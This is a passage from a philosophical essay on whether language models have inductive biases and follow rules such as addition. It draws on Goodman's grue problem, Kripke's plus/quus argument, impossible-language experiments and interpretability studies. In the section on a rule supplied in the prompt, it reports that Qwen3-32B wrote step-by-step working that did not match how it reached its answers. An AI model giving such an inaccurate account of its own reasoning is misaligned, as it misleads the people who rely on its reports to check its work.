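As Yang and colleagues emphasize, the transformers scored above chance on all four tests without direct examples. But the 5-gram program in the last column, which looks back only four words, did better than the transformer on questions and equally well on "wanna", so success on those tests need not involve grammar. The evidence for grammar is stronger on islands, and on binding once the models had more text. With 50 million words, the transformer scored 65% on binding and the 5-gram program 43%.

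Putting the direct examples back hardly changed the results for islands, questions and binding, so the transformers were evidently not relying on them, though there were very few to copy in either case. For "wanna", the models that had direct examples scored very differently from run to run.

The content of the rest of the text mattered more. Transformers trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia, where "wanna" is extremely rare, scored 26% on that test. However, about a tenth of the 10-million-word version of the speech-like text came from stories written by another language model.

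Children also improve faster than the models as they hear more language. Yang and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding three biases to the models: practice with nested brackets, attention guided by sentence structure, and a short memory that lengthened during training. These changes improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently help on the four tests. If a bias explains children's efficiency, it does not seem to be one of these three.

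### Impossible languages

Experimenters can remove examples to see what a model learns without them, or replace a natural pattern with an unnatural one to see whether the model is biased toward the natural one. Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn impossible languages, which no child could acquire, just as easily as real ones. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim by altering English text and training GPT-2 from scratch on each version five times. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words. Others put a marker for singular or plural four words after the verb instead of directly after it.

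The usual measure is perplexity,

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ) ),

where p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it, and N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. GPT-2 had its lowest perplexity on the unaltered version in each group, though the differences were small for the misplaced markers. There, a closer test showed that the model could learn to expect a marker four words later, but less well than one directly after the verb.

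The meaning of such a gap depends on how the text was altered. If every sentence is shuffled at random, all learners must do worse, so the gap reflects the data rather than a bias. Ten different words can stand in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so a random order adds about 22 bits per sentence to any predictor's loss, most of which it could avoid in English. Other alterations, such as a fixed shuffle for each sentence length, are reversible. Each altered sentence then corresponds to exactly one English sentence and is equally probable, so an ideal predictor would have the same perplexity on both, and any gap must come from the learner.

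Kallini and colleagues suggest that the learner is biased towards languages with information locality, where words that help predict each other are close together. People may share this bias, because they also process language one word at a time. But GPT-2 also learned to count four tokens more easily than four words, and people do not hear tokens, so at least one of its biases is probably not human.

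*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) cites Tim Hunter's published objection that Kallini and colleagues "do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones". Linguists usually say that human grammar depends on constituents (phrases), not on counting. But the rule "directly after the verb" can also be a counting rule, with a count of zero. GPT-2's preference for it may therefore be a preference for short distances, which would not show whether the model favours rules about phrases.

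### Replications and disputes

*Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the method to other languages and found some human-like biases, though not full agreement with people. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) got a negative result. They altered nine languages in six ways and compared GPT-2's perplexity on each original and its altered version. The original was easier in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce (p = 0.892). In most cases the two learning curves almost coincided.

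Two of the six alterations account for most of the failures. One reversed whole sentences and the other swapped the first and third tokens. For each, the original was easier in only two of nine languages. Neither alteration changes locality much, since reversal keeps every pair of words the same distance apart and the swap moves only two tokens. The other four alterations made the language harder in 24 of 36 comparisons. This is the direction the locality hypothesis predicts, but the result is not statistically significant, and excluding the worst results after seeing them biases the comparison in the hypothesis's favor.

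Ziv and colleagues also used different tokens and training settings, and their computing time suggests that they trained one model per language version, whereas Kallini and colleagues trained five. They acknowledge that these differences could have affected the results, but argue that a real link between ease of learning and human language should not depend on such choices. This is a fair point about large biases, but a single run could easily miss a small one.

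Results for reversed text depend heavily on the details of the experiment. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 ended with more than twice the training loss on reversed text (1.81) as on natural text (0.83). Training lasted only about 140 to 170 steps, and such a low loss on natural text so early suggests either very repetitive text or a model already trained on some English. Other researchers found almost no difference between natural and fully reversed text.

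In *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), Jia, Zhang and colleagues tested larger models on the altered versions of English. The table gives the increase in perplexity compared with unaltered text.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (114 million weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Marker four words late | 33% | 13% | 1% |
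| Part of each sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Whole sentence reversed | 1% | −0.5% | not reported |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, and so can master impossible languages. The gaps do shrink for every reversible alteration. But Llama and Qwen had already learned from enormous amounts of ordinary text, and the researchers only fine-tuned them on the altered English. A model that knows English can learn to unscramble it, which is different from learning scrambled English from scratch. All the Qwen models had this advantage, and among them the gap for the fixed shuffle fell only from 22% at half a billion weights to 17% at 14 billion, so size may matter less than the table suggests.

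Critics draw opposite conclusions from the same mixed results. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that language models do not learn as people do, because they easily learn even some impossible languages. This argument works against the claim that models and people have the same biases, but not against the weaker claim that they share some. The gap for the fixed shuffle is good evidence that networks have at least one bias of their own.

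Languages that are unlikely but not impossible may be a better test, because people can learn them. Ziv and colleagues mention work by Tianyang Xu and colleagues on unusual word orders, which suggested that language models might account for some common patterns without strong built-in linguistic biases. But Ziv and colleagues point out that communication needs or historical accident can also produce such patterns, so a model's match with them need not reflect how people learn.

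### Giving a network a human-like prior

A more direct way to study biases is to install one. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, started from Rational Rules, an existing Bayesian model of how people learn categories. Its prior favours short logical formulas such as "feature 3 is present and feature 2 is absent". They drew 10,000 rules from this prior and used them to train a small network by meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which a network learns new tasks quickly:

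1. Start from weights θ and take a training step on a few labelled examples of one rule.
2. Measure the network's error on all 16 possible objects.
3. Adjust θ so that the error after such a step would be smaller.
4. Repeat with the next rule.

They then gave the network a task from a 1978 psychology experiment. A learner sees nine objects, each with four features that are present (1) or absent (0), and learns that five belong to category A and four to category B. It then classifies all 16 objects, including seven new ones. For some of the new objects, the table shows how often people chose category A and the probability each network assigned to that category.

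| New object | People | Network with the installed prior | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 82% | 84% | 52% |
| 0110 | 56% | 56% | 52% |
| 1010 | 32% | 39% | 52% |
| 1011 | 20% | 19% | 52% |

Across all 16 objects, the network with the installed prior accounted for 95% of the variation in people's answers, and the standard network accounted for none of it. But the standard network had barely learned anything, since it gave 52% for every object, including the nine it had trained on. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that standard networks generalize differently from people. A better control would have been a standard network trained until it fitted the nine examples.

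The other network's result is still impressive, and it makes biases harder to separate from data. The network's prior came entirely from its earlier training, which was based on a model that psychologists had designed to match people. A language model's pretraining may work in a similar way, by turning other people's inductions into a prior for new examples. The same method could presumably produce a prior that favours grue, if the 10,000 rules were short formulas about grueness and date instead of colour and date.

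### What the experiments cannot separate

Text records both facts about the world and people's habits of prediction. "These emeralds are green" is a report and "the next one will be green" is a projection, but both use the same predicate. People's habits developed in response to what they observed, so the facts and the habits in ordinary text nearly always agree. Models can learn groupings from plain reports, as they did with the invented creatures, so a model could come to expect green emeralds from reports alone, from predictions alone, or from both.

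Filtering does not solve this, because related sentences remain in the training data. Their influence is even harder to control in models that have learned many languages. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) acknowledges that a pattern that is wrong in one language may be familiar to a multilingual model from another. The problem would be worse still for emeralds, because a corpus without predictions about emeralds would still contain predictions about grass, paint and frogs.

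Grammar may also be a poor guide to induction in general. English puts "two" before "fluffy" only because English speakers do, whereas the colour of the next emerald does not depend on what anyone says about it. Languages have also passed through many generations of learners, so they may have come to suit human biases in a way that emeralds have not. No experiment has shown that a bias towards keeping related words close together leads to a bias towards expecting tomorrow to be like today, though the two might be similar.

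### A corpus written by grue speakers

The missing experiment is to train a model on text whose writers project grue-like predicates. These writers would have to be simulated. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) is a small precedent. It trained simple models on up to 10 million texts that simulated speakers wrote about a world with three possible states and seven possible utterances. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that 10 million words may be enough for a small transformer to learn some general patterns.

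Suppose the simulated world contains several thousand invented kinds of stone, and that each kind has its own "turning day". The writers produce two sorts of sentence: reports of the colours they have found, and predictions of the colours they will find. Two things then vary independently:

- **The facts:** Either each kind keeps its colour after its turning day, or green and blue swap.
- **The habits:** Either the writers predict that colours will stay the same, or they predict a swap.

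This gives four corpora. In two of them, the writers keep predicting the same way even though their predictions fail, which is unrealistic but necessary to separate habits from facts. A fifth corpus would reproduce Goodman's situation. Its writers would predict a swap, but every report would come from before the turning day, so their prediction would still be untested. A sixth would have the same reports and no predictions, to show what the network expects by default.

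The test would use new kinds of stone described to the model only in a few early reports. The experimenter would ask the model to complete both a prediction and a later report. Each sentence should state whether the turning day has passed, so that trouble comparing dates is not mistaken for a preference for constancy.

| Corpus | Result for new kinds of stone | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Colours stay the same, writers predict a swap | Swap in predictions, no swap in reports | The model has learned the habit and the facts separately |
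| Colours stay the same, writers predict a swap | Swap in both | A habit can outweigh the facts in the same text |
| Colours stay the same, writers predict a swap | No swap in either | The facts or the network's own bias outweigh the habit |
| No later reports, writers predict a swap | Swap in both | Human-like habits of prediction are enough to make a model project grue |
| No later reports, writers predict a swap | No swap in either | The network has a bias towards constancy that resists the habit |

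The experimenter should also measure how much text a model needs to learn each pattern. If the model needs far fewer sentences to learn that colours stay the same than to learn that they swap, even when the writers' predictions are always right, that would be evidence of a bias.

Changing the writers' vocabulary to "grue" and "bleen" as well would add nothing for a model that learns only from text, since an untrained network treats those words as interchangeable with "green" and "blue". Text by grue speakers in a world where colours swap would have the same pattern as text by green speakers in a world where colours stay the same. The two cases would differ for the model only if it also received pictures of the stones.

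If the habit alone made a model project grue, this would support the descriptive part of Goodman's theory, since a practice could then pass from one learner to the next through its written record. It would not prove that today's models expect green emeralds because of habit, since ordinary text also contains the facts. A follow-up could measure how strong the habit is by showing the model reports of stones that kept their colour after the turning day, one at a time, and counting how many it takes before the model stops predicting a swap.

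## Whether a network's behaviour shows that it follows plus and not quus

A network that answers 125 to 68 + 57 is not following quus with its limit at 57, and further questions can rule out similar functions with higher limits. According to a dispositional theory of meaning, what a network means by "+" is the function its answers would match if we asked it every possible sum. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, as a glass is disposed to break if someone drops it, even if nobody ever does. On this theory, a person means plus if she is disposed to answer addition questions with the sum, including questions nobody has asked her. Kripke spent longer on this reply to his sceptic than on any other.

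### Kripke's objections to dispositions

Kripke's first objection is that dispositions are finite. People die, and numbers soon become too long for anyone to take in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a function, skaddition, that gives the sum when the numbers are small enough for us to have any disposition to add them, and 5 otherwise. Every answer a person is disposed to give fits skaddition as well as plus. We could reply that she would give the sum with a large enough brain and a long enough life. Kripke answered that we have no idea what such a person would do, and that she might go mad. If we stipulate that she would carry out her intention to add, we have assumed what we were supposed to explain.

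Kripke also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that he is wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means by "+", he means a function that leaves out the carrying, and 28 is the right answer.

Finally, a disposition determines what someone will say, but not what she should say if she means plus. Kripke thought almost every objection to the dispositional theory comes down to this one.

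Simon Blackburn answered the first objection that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though we have no way to get it there. Similarly, a person's dispositions might extend to any sum she would reach by repeating procedures she already uses. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, which does not show that she could become world champion with the brain she has.

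Jared Warren tries to account for mistakes by counting only the answers a person gives in normal conditions, when sober and rested, and by requiring the share of wrong answers to shrink towards zero as the person does more sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that someone could meet this description while meaning a quus-like function and consistently miscalculating it. This possibility is far-fetched, but that doesn't answer the objection, because the sceptic's other proposals are far-fetched too.

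The third objection is the most disputed. Several philosophers, including Anandi Hattiangadi and Åsa Wikforss, deny that meaning is normative in Kripke's sense. They argue that a word can have correct and incorrect uses without anyone having a duty to use it correctly. If they are right, a dispositional theory still has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it does not have to explain an obligation to give the right ones.

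### A complete record of dispositions

Kripke also considered the suggestion that a machine could embody the addition function. He replied that a real machine is finite and can break down, and that what counts as a breakdown depends on what its designer intended.

A neural network seems a better candidate than the machines Kripke had in mind. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers know all of a network's weights, can compute its output for any input, and can repeat every experiment exactly. But this knowledge makes Kripke's first two objections more precise and does not remove them.

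A language model can take in only a limited number of tokens, so it has no disposition towards numbers that do not fit. For any such limit, a version of skaddition gives the sum when the numbers fit and 5 when they do not. Researchers can often run the same weights on numbers longer than any in the training data, so they can partly measure Blackburn's extended disposition in a network, whereas nobody can give a person a larger brain to see what she would say.

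Explaining what makes an output a mistake is harder. A network with fixed weights always does what those weights determine, so when it fails to carry a digit in addition, nothing in the weights marks that step as an error. The standard of correctness has to come from somewhere else, such as the correct answers used in training or the people who use the model.

### Numbers longer than those in training

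In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) fine-tuned small and medium-sized models on sums of numbers up to a fixed length, then tested them on sums of longer numbers. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
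|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

These models do not produce the sum when the conditions are extended. A simple dispositional theory would have to say that Llama-3.2-1B means a function uncomfortably close to quus, one that matches plus up to 15 digits, exactly where its training examples end, and differs from plus beyond that.

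A good part of the failure probably came from lining up the digits, since the column markers in the last row improved accuracy so much. The markers show which digits belong in the same column, but not how to add or carry. Trouble lining up digits doesn't mean the model has switched to another function, any more than it does for a child who adds correctly on squared paper but gets lost on plain paper.

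### A rule in the prompt

Barman and colleagues also tested whether models can apply a rule that the prompt states in full. They gave five larger models a procedure for adding two numbers from right to left. At each step, the model adds the last digits of both numbers and any carry, writes the new digit in front of the answer so far, and deletes the digits it has used. For 95 + 17, the correct record is:

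| Step | First number | Second number | Carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 17 | 0 | (empty) |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

The final carry then goes in front, which gives 112. The models had to write out every step and then the sum, for 100 pairs of numbers at each length.

Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps.

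In its written steps across 1,000 problems of all lengths, Qwen3-32B deleted the used digits correctly almost every time. But its carry was right in only 49% of steps, about what it would have scored by always writing the same carry, and its new digit was right in only 14%. For 55,900 + 40,560, it added a zero to the answer at every step, so its written steps led to 100,000, but it then gave the correct sum, 96,460. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its written steps.

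The model was evidently adding in some other way and filling in the record as a separate task. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Qwen3-32B did not use the supplied rule, but weaker evidence about whether it follows any rule for addition. The prompt still helped it with long numbers. At 35 digits it scored higher with the prompt than when asked only for the sum (26%) or when asked to work step by step in its own way (14%). Perhaps deleting the digits one at a time helped it keep the columns aligned.

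In a further experiment, Barman and colleagues tested writing a formula separately from using it. They paired each of 214 school word problems with one that had the same structure but different quantities. In one pair, the first problem has a woman who produces 16 eggs a day, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In the second, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The model wrote a formula for the first problem, (a − b − c) × d, and then had to apply it to the second.

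Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved the second problems about equally well when asked directly (91.6% and 90.2%), but scored 86.9% and 72.0% when they applied their own formulas. When the largest quantity had 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 43.5%. At that size, it got the right answer from 90 of its 191 correct formulas, compared with 181 of 191 at the original size.

Qwen3-32B's score seems to have fallen mainly because the task required arithmetic with long numbers. In a control by Barman and colleagues, the model received the same list of 13-digit quantities but had to answer directly, without first writing a formula. It scored 45.3%, nearly the same as when it wrote the formula first. Barman and colleagues conclude that forming an abstraction does not ensure the ability to apply it, but difficulty with arithmetic is a simpler explanation.

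### Slips and different rules

Kripke's plus/quus argument doesn't predict any behaviour, since his sceptic would raise the same doubt about someone who never got a sum wrong. Barman and colleagues nonetheless present the models' collapse on longer numbers as what it predicts. They also hold that no finite run of successes would show that a model had acquired a rule, and that any help from better training or tools adds structure beyond finite use. The collapse therefore cannot do much to support their philosophical claim, because they would not have counted success against it. The experiments are more useful as evidence about which function the models compute.

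That evidence counts against quus, because a model following quus would go wrong in the same way every time. A model that was adding and sometimes slipped would behave differently. Suppose it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that a whole n-digit sum is right is then

pⁿ.

For Qwen3-32B with the supplied rule, 90% accuracy on five-digit numbers implies that p is about 0.979, or one slip in every 48 digits. The same slip rate would give 48% accuracy on 35-digit numbers and 35% on 50-digit numbers. The actual scores were 39% and 28%, so occasional slips, which became slightly more common as the numbers grew, explain most of the decline.

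They don't explain the other results as well. Llama-3.1-70B should have scored about 25% at 35 digits and scored zero. In the fine-tuned models, a slip rate low enough for 94% accuracy on numbers of up to 15 digits could not produce 0.1% accuracy one or two digits later. Something else must go wrong at the boundary. Better tests could help to show what it is:

| Test | If the model is adding and slips | If it follows a quus-like rule |
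|---|---|---|
| Look at the wrong answers | Most are one or two digits off | They fit a pattern that predicts new answers |
| Ask the same sum in different words | The wrong answer often changes | The answer stays the same |
| Show its answer beside the correct one | It often prefers the correct one | It prefers its own |

If a model failed to track the columns, its errors would follow yet another pattern, such as answers with a digit missing. The published scores show only whether each sum was completely right, so we cannot answer these questions from them.

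Even with a full set of such tests, we could not tell whether a regular pattern was a mistake. Smith's answers also follow a pattern, but we say that he forgets to carry, not that he has a rule of his own. The tests can separate regular from irregular behaviour, but someone still has to decide which function to compare the regular behaviour with.

The models in these experiments are also far behind the strongest ones of late 2026, and Barman and colleagues turned off the Qwen models' extended reasoning. The strongest models now write long mathematical proofs that a computer checks line by line. A proof about all numbers cannot rest on a memorized table of sums. It typically relies on a definition such as:

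- x + 0 = x
- x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1

Quus does not satisfy the second line of this definition. Since 56 quus 56 is 112, that line requires 56 quus 57 to be 113, but it is 5. Using the definition correctly throughout a long proof is therefore much better evidence that a model is working with plus than adding 35-digit numbers without error.

Kripke's sceptic also has an answer to this. He denies that general laws of arithmetic can settle what the model means, because he can ask what it means by "+ 1" and "every x". He treats counting the same way. If someone explains addition as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result, perhaps by "count" she always meant "quount", which differs from counting for large heaps.

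### How networks add

Researchers can look at how a network produces its answers instead of collecting more of them. They try to find a circuit, a set of the network's parts that together carry out one task.

The clearest example comes from small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how one such network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It relies on the identity

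cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)),

where a and b are the two numbers and w sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. On a single circle, neighbouring answers get nearly the same score. The network therefore uses several circles with different values of w, and only the correct answer scores well on all of them.

Kripke's first objection does not apply if the numbers wrap around at 100, because there are then only 10,000 possible sums and an experimenter can check every one. The other two objections remain, because a complete table of the network's answers does not show what would make any answer wrong.

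Language models do arithmetic in less tidy ways. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models on problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different problem, to see which parts affected the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of the models' correct answers. Many of these neurons follow simple rules of thumb. One responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range a little more likely. Many small effects like this combine to make the right answer, 158, the most likely. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorized answers.

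*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku splits addition between pathways in a similar way. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is about 92, and another uses the last digits to compute that it ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports something closer to a general method. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for several kinds of addition, including ordinary sums and questions about months. To find the month eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, which a later step turns into February. The neurons use circular representations of numbers that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100.

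### Whether the mechanism identifies the rule

David Lewis's reply to Kripke makes such findings look decisive. He wrote that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, that quadding means doing something different, and that nothing in the person amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases. This is hard to check in a person, but in a network researchers can look for a part that tests whether a number has passed some limit and changes the answer if it has. If they understood the whole mechanism and found no such part, that would be strong evidence against any quus-like function with a limit in the range they had studied.

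A mechanism can also support predictions about sums nobody has tried. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a general circuit gives us reason to trust a model on new cases, as long as the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit keeps controlling the answer. An experiment by Barman and colleagues shows why that condition matters. They gave Llama-3.2-1B extra training that encouraged it to represent numbers in a structured way. Afterwards, a simple classifier could read the last digit of the sum from the model's internal activity 85% of the time, up from 13%. But the model still got only 0.1% of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than those in training.

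The heuristics create a problem for Lewis's reply, because they do different things in different cases. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 contributes little or nothing elsewhere. If we judged a network by whether its parts go on in the same way, one that always gave the right sum might look like a quadder. A gerrymandered mechanism can compute plus, so we cannot tell which function a network computes from how uniform its method looks. Lewis could reply that his claim was about functions, not methods, since quus is "worse by a disjunction" however anyone computes it. But then his argument depends on plus being the more natural function, and inspecting the network adds little. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions.

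The sceptic's question can also be asked about a mechanism inside a network, such as the 28 neurons in Llama. Each of their circles repeats after a number that divides 100, so 14 and 114 fall at the same point on every circle. The neurons might be computing plus or addition that wraps around at 100. Both functions give the same answers to questions about months and weekdays with small numbers. The researchers had to amplify the neurons' signals tenfold to change the model's answers reliably, which suggests that other parts of the network also affect the answers, and presumably one of them supplies the hundreds. That would explain how the model gets 114 right, but not which function these neurons compute. The disjunction problem arises here too, since the same state could represent either "14" or "14 or 114".

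A task can also have more than one circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews a study that trained small networks on logical functions and found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched what a single network did internally. Different tasks can also appear to share a circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), one method found identical circuits in Google's Gemma-2 models for a logic task and for working out which person in a sentence received something. Circuits described neuron by neuron overlapped much less, so some of this ambiguity comes from describing the network too coarsely. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with similar circular representations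 of numbers can differ in how they organize and use them, so a shared representation does not guarantee a shared method.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. They argue that a network contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, and that a proposed explanation is faithful only if it matches the network's internal steps as well as its outputs. This test would eliminate many rival explanations. However, they define faithfulness over a chosen range of inputs. Goodman's problem therefore recurs, because two explanations could match every step within that range and differ outside it.

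Finding a mechanism is therefore the best available way to learn which function a network will go on computing, and much better than collecting more answers. But for Kripke's sceptic, the mechanism is one more finite fact. It can show that a network would answer 5 to some very long sum, but not whether that answer would be a malfunction or the answer the network meant to give.

### Correction by a community

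Kripke's solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, was to stop looking for a fact that makes someone mean plus and ask when we are entitled to say that she does. We are entitled to say so when her answers agree with ours often enough, especially on simple sums, and her mistakes look like slips in a procedure like ours. This practice is useful because it helps us judge whom we can deal with. A customer who asks for five apples can do business with a grocer who counts out five. A person alone on an island since birth has nobody to disagree with, so whatever seems right to him is right, and the idea of a mistake does not apply.

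Many philosophers reject this solution. Blackburn points out that a community's dispositions are finite too, so everything its members say also fits skaddition, and whatever seems right to the whole community is right. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker hold that a regular practice over time is enough for someone to follow a rule, even alone on an island.

The strongest language models seem to pass Kripke's test. They agree with us on simple sums, and people already rely on them much as they rely on the grocer. Qwen3-32B is harder to judge because it gets most short sums right, but its written procedure matches neither our procedure nor its own answers. A teacher who saw only the answers would say that it can add, but might hesitate after reading the working.

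Some philosophers would say that passing a test is not enough to show that a model follows a rule, because a thing can conform to a pattern without following a rule, as a planet conforms to Kepler's laws. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that in conversations between people and language models, only the people decide what counts as correct, and only they are accountable for it. On this view, following a rule means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge you and you bear the consequences. No test of ability can show that a model holds such a position, however capable it becomes. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give one to an artificial system. Barman and colleagues make the related point that a model taking a test is compared only with a fixed record of past judgments, whereas a speaker answers to a practice that is still going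 on.

One reply is that training and use supply a practice of correction. Pretraining adjusts a model whenever it badly predicts what people wrote. Human raters then reward some answers over others, users complain about wrong sums, and developers can use those complaints to train the next version. Esanu, in *Scrutinizing the foundations*, compares a language model that treats its own output as evidence about the world to someone with a private language. She thinks human feedback limits this tendency in models of the GPT-3.5 generation but does not eliminate it. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) offers a way to connect such training with norms. On its account, people inside a practice follow its rules, but an outsider can describe the same rules as dispositions of the practice as a whole. If this is right, training that shapes a model's dispositions to fit the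 practice may do part of what teaching does for a child.

This reply answers the point about frozen tests fairly well, but not the point about conforming. An engineer can correct a thermostat by recalibrating it, but the thermostat still follows no rule. Hannah Ginsborg holds that a speaker means something by a word only if she is disposed to use it in certain ways and also takes those uses to be appropriate. The thermostat seems to fail the second condition. A model that revises a proof after the checker rejects it, or keeps to 125 when a user insists on 5, is more like such a speaker than a model whose weights somebody else adjusts. A model that gave in to every user would resemble the man on the island, because whatever seemed right to the user would be right.

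Experimenters could measure how often a model accepts good corrections and resists bad ones. A high score would show that the model distinguishes the two, but the sceptic could call this one more disposition and ask what makes it a disposition to correct errors in addition rather than in skaddition. Blackburn's objection leads to the same question about human teachers, whose corrections are also finite in number. If correction is enough to make people rule-followers, anyone who denies that models follow rules has to argue from their lack of accountability rather than from their finite training.
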